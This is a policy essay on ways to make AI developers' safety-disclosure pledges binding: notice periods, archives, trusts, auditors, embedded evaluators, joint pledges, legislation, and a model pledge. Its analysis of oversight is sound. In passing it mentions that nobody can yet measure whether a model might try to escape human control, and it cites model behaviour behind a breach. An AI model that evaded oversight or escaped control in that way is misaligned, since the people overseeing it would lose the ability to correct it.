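|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period and public record of changes | The company, after waiting | The length of the period | Anyone who compares the record with what the company does | Criticism while the old promise still binds |
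| Outside archive | The company | None | The archivist, if the text changed | Embarrassment, if anyone reports the edit |
| Contract with a customer | The customer | Whatever the contract provides | The customer | Damages or lost business |
| Consent of an independent trust | The trust | None, unless the trust insists | The trust, if someone tells it | A dispute with the trustees |
| Periodic audit | The company, unless a law or contract requires the audit | Usually none | The auditor, at the next audit | Awkward questions about why the auditor left |
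| Embedded evaluators | The company | None promised so far | The evaluators, perhaps within weeks | A public statement from the evaluators |
| Joint promise | The other signatories | Whatever they agreed | Rivals, who watch one another closely | Other signatories may leave too |

### Notice and records

Anthropic keeps every version of its safety policy since 2023 on a public page. In mid-2026 the page had marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic had rewritten the whole text for version 3.0, so a comparison would have been mostly crossed-out text, but this was the change readers most needed help following.

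Unlike a record of changes, advance notice lets people act before a change takes effect. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises advance notice of changes to its safety policies. But in its 2024 terms of use, OpenAI promised ChatGPT users at least 30 days' notice of changes that would materially harm them, so it knows how to operate such a rule.

WhatsApp's experience suggests that advance notice of a policy change can give users time to leave and make a company explain itself, but does not let users block the change. In January 2021, WhatsApp told users that they would have to accept a new privacy policy by 8 February. Many moved to rival services, and WhatsApp postponed the deadline to May, but it then went ahead with the policy.

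Outsiders can also keep records without the company's permission. The Midas Project runs Watchtower, a public log of changes to AI companies' policies and web pages. A developer that changes its mind can't delete entries from the log. But the log covers only what companies publish, so it would miss a developer dropping two tests without changing its policy.

Archives also depend on whoever runs them. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project for information about its funding, as part of its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit. A small non-profit can run out of money or give up, so it is safer if several groups keep copies.

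### Giving someone else the power of release

If a developer's contract with a customer includes a disclosure duty, the developer needs the customer's consent to end that duty. But a customer such as a bank might waive the clause for a modest discount, much as the third party in Schelling's example might release the house buyer. The clause is harder to withdraw if it requires public disclosure and appears in many contracts, because the developer would then have to buy its release from each customer separately.

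A contract with an outside reviewer can protect publication in a similar way. A reviewer's reputation depends partly on publishing what it finds, so it has a stronger reason than a bank to refuse to waive the publication requirement. But it may also want the company to invite it back, which gives it a reason to agree.

Anthropic has given some power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Since April 2026, Anthropic has needed the trust's approval for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, so management can't replace a demanding reviewer with a friendly one unless the trustees agree. Anthropic also has to brief the trust regularly, and in March it published a policy that gives employees more ways to report possible violations, including informal inquiries. Without such channels, the trustees would know mainly what management chose to tell them.

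The trust's power over reviewers comes from the safety policy. Under version 2, the board only had to consult the trust before changing that policy. If that is still true, the board could remove this power in the next version, though the trustees could make that uncomfortable for the directors they elect.

The trustees' power to elect Anthropic's directors is more secure because it is in the company's charter. Anthropic said in 2023 that changes to the trust normally need the trustees' agreement, but that a large enough majority of shareholders could make changes without it. The stock market listing may have altered the details. A promise not to weaken disclosure without the trust's consent would be much harder to withdraw if it were in the charter rather than in the policy.

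### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An external auditor of the kind the White House accord calls for usually visits at intervals, and a company that dislikes the findings may be able to hire a different one. American securities law addresses this problem for financial audits by requiring a listed company that changes its auditor to announce the change within four business days and report certain disagreements. The former auditor also writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. An AI developer could promise to follow the same procedure for its safety auditor, which would be little burden unless it expected a serious disagreement with one.

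On 12 September 2026 Anthropic promised closer scrutiny than a periodic audit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that developers give outside teams "ongoing, employee-like access" so that those teams could check whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine how the company trains its models. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now", and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Nolan's (2026) headline, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, made the access sound more secure than the essay did, because "ongoing" access has no end date but also no minimum term.

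Evaluators who see the training can catch problems that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the argument, but the point about timing seems right.

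Anthropic's first embedded team came from METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, by 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

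These terms may be partly the result of bargaining. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and CNA cites a source who said that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will be able to publish without approval but will see less than METR.

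thezvi concluded that the pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI had "not entirely survived contact with reality", because both companies have intellectual property to protect. It would be hard to call this a breach by Anthropic. Amodei didn't specify which employees' access he had in mind, and plenty of employees can't see everything. But someone who had read only the September essay might reasonably have expected fewer locked doors.

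OpenAI has published principles for third-party assessments (Apollo Research, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), but it does not appear to have announced which evaluators have employee-like access or on what terms. Based on the public evidence, Anthropic has carried out most of its pledge, while OpenAI has yet to carry out most of its own.

#### What six people can check

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

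Even if 60 evaluators read everything, they might still be unable to say whether a company's conclusion about risk is right. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

Both objections apply more strongly to a judgement of overall risk than to a check on disclosure. If a developer promises to publish the results of every dangerous-capability test it runs, six people with access to the test records could probably tell whether any results were left out. A higher chance of being caught would also give the developer more reason to keep a burdensome promise, as in the earlier model of trust and detection.

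Access to a company's internal data and staff has already given the public information it would not otherwise have had. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that METR reviewed internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. Readers would have had more reason to doubt such a figure if Anthropic had published it by itself.

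The evaluators' independence is harder to secure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires them to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic chooses which evaluators get access, and an evaluator that lost access would lose the work that makes it influential. It therefore has some reason to avoid a quarrel with Anthropic even if it takes no money from the company.

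### Promises that depend on others signing

A developer that is willing to publish only if its rivals do can sign a promise that takes effect once enough of them have signed the same text. American states have used this method in the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Each member promises to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote for president, but only once the members together hold a majority of all electoral votes. A state can leave, but a withdrawal shortly before an election doesn't take effect until after it.

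A hypothetical example shows why the threshold matters. Suppose each of six developers loses 3 units of value by publishing its test results, but every developer that publishes increases public trust, which is worth 1 unit to each of the six. A developer that publishes alone loses 2 units overall, while each gains 3 if all six publish.

If the promise requires all six companies to sign, none of them wants to leave, because one departure would end the arrangement and leave everyone with nothing. But any one company can prevent it from starting by refusing to sign. If only four signatures are required, the promise can take effect without the two least willing companies, and each signatory still gains 1. The two that stay out gain 4 without publishing anything, so each company would prefer to be one of them.

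No joint disclosure promise of this kind appears to exist among frontier developers. Companies that signed the White House accord are not bound more firmly because others signed it too. In his September essay, Amodei warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, but he was writing about limits on the pace of development, where competition law is an obvious obstacle. An agreement to publish safety tests should be much easier to defend, since customers would get more information and no company would have to sell less.

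### Why Amodei wants his own promises made compulsory

On 30 November Amodei called for federal legislation on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how quickly AI can improve its successors, and a pace of development that depends on progress in safety. Amodei described Anthropic's own actions as first steps that "we hope to formalize over time". Because this is only a hope, the company could for now abandon most of these steps without breaking a promise.

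The disclosure Amodei asked for would begin earlier than most existing law requires. Companies would have to assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally. According to HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, the public would also learn of serious incidents, while independent evaluators or regulators would see sensitive material that might never be published. Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models, and regulators could block a release or a training run.

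In June, Anthropic proposed more detailed publication rules. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the largest developers would have to publish a safety framework, system cards for high-risk models and a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic already promises most of this voluntarily, so the rules would mainly affect its rivals and limit its own freedom to stop.

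*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reports that Amodei wants a law to cover rivals because one careless developer can endanger the public even if all the others follow good standards. A law would also make competitors bear costs that Anthropic already bears. That would be convenient for Anthropic, but it would also remove the temptation to save money by staying silent.

His other reason applies to Anthropic itself. In June 2025 he argued that legislation might become necessary because companies' incentives to disclose could change as models became more powerful (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). A chief executive who foresees this has a reason to want a law now, while he still wants to disclose. Legislators could later repeal the law, but the company couldn't do so on its own. In November he wrote that "no one should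 trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted by thezvi).

HotAir suspects a self-interested motive and claims that the rules would rely on institutions that Anthropic and its associates directly control. That claim is hard to reconcile with METR publicly questioning Anthropic's judgement about a risk threshold in November. But the field is small and people in it know one another, which is a good reason for a government to license evaluators instead of letting developers choose them. Amodei's proposal would allow such licensing for the compulsory tests.

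The wording of any bill will matter more than the essay. thezvi criticised an earlier draft bill, leaked from Anthropic, for overriding so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, leave states free to go further in most areas, and not protect companies that comply from lawsuits. Congress may take up the subject after Democrats gain control of both houses in January, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House may be unreceptive.

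### Redrafting a weak pledge

Until a law arrives, a company can do a good deal by writing its promises better. Suppose a developer's website says, "We aim to share safety information about our models." The company could satisfy this with one blog post a year. It could replace the sentence with the following pledge:

> On the day we first let customers or the public use a new model, we will publish a Safety Report on it. The report will list every test of dangerous capabilities we ran on the model, with the results. An outside evaluator, chosen by our independent trustees, will have access to our test records and will, within 30 days, publish its view of whether the report is complete. We may leave out a passage only if publishing it would help someone cause serious harm. We will mark each omission, give the general reason and show the passage to the evaluator, which may say publicly whether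 it agrees. We will not weaken this pledge, including this sentence, until 90 days after we publish the proposed change and our reasons.

| Addition | What it buys | Way out that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A named document that lists every test | Critics can point to something missing | Run fewer tests |
| A deadline on the first day of use | The label "experimental" no longer excuses a delay | Keep the model internal, or call it an update to an old one |
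| A checker with access to records | Someone can compare the report with what the company did | Keep poor records, or overwhelm a small team |
| An exception procedure | The company can't pass off an embarrassing result as a dangerous one without the evaluator seeing it | Persuade a timid evaluator |
| A notice period that protects itself | Customers and officials have 90 days to respond | Announce the change and wait |

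Under a 90-day notice period, a developer that announces on 1 March that it will stop publishing the reports can stop on 30 May. A model that it releases on 20 April still needs a full report. The developer could avoid the report by holding the model back for 40 days, but that is a long delay when a rival may release something similar in the meantime.

An honest company that makes the pledge gives up staff time and some control over its publicity. The pledge doesn't commit the company to any particular safeguard or to a pause, so it avoids most of Karnofsky's objections to rigid rules. The company would also need to specify the evaluator's access in a contract, because an evaluator with no right to see the records could only report being refused.

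The hardest loophole to close is that a developer can disclose less by running fewer tests. A fixed list of compulsory tests would soon be out of date, and a developer might keep running useless ones to comply. A simpler remedy is to add one more sentence to the pledge: "The report will also name any test in our previous report that we did not repeat, and explain why."
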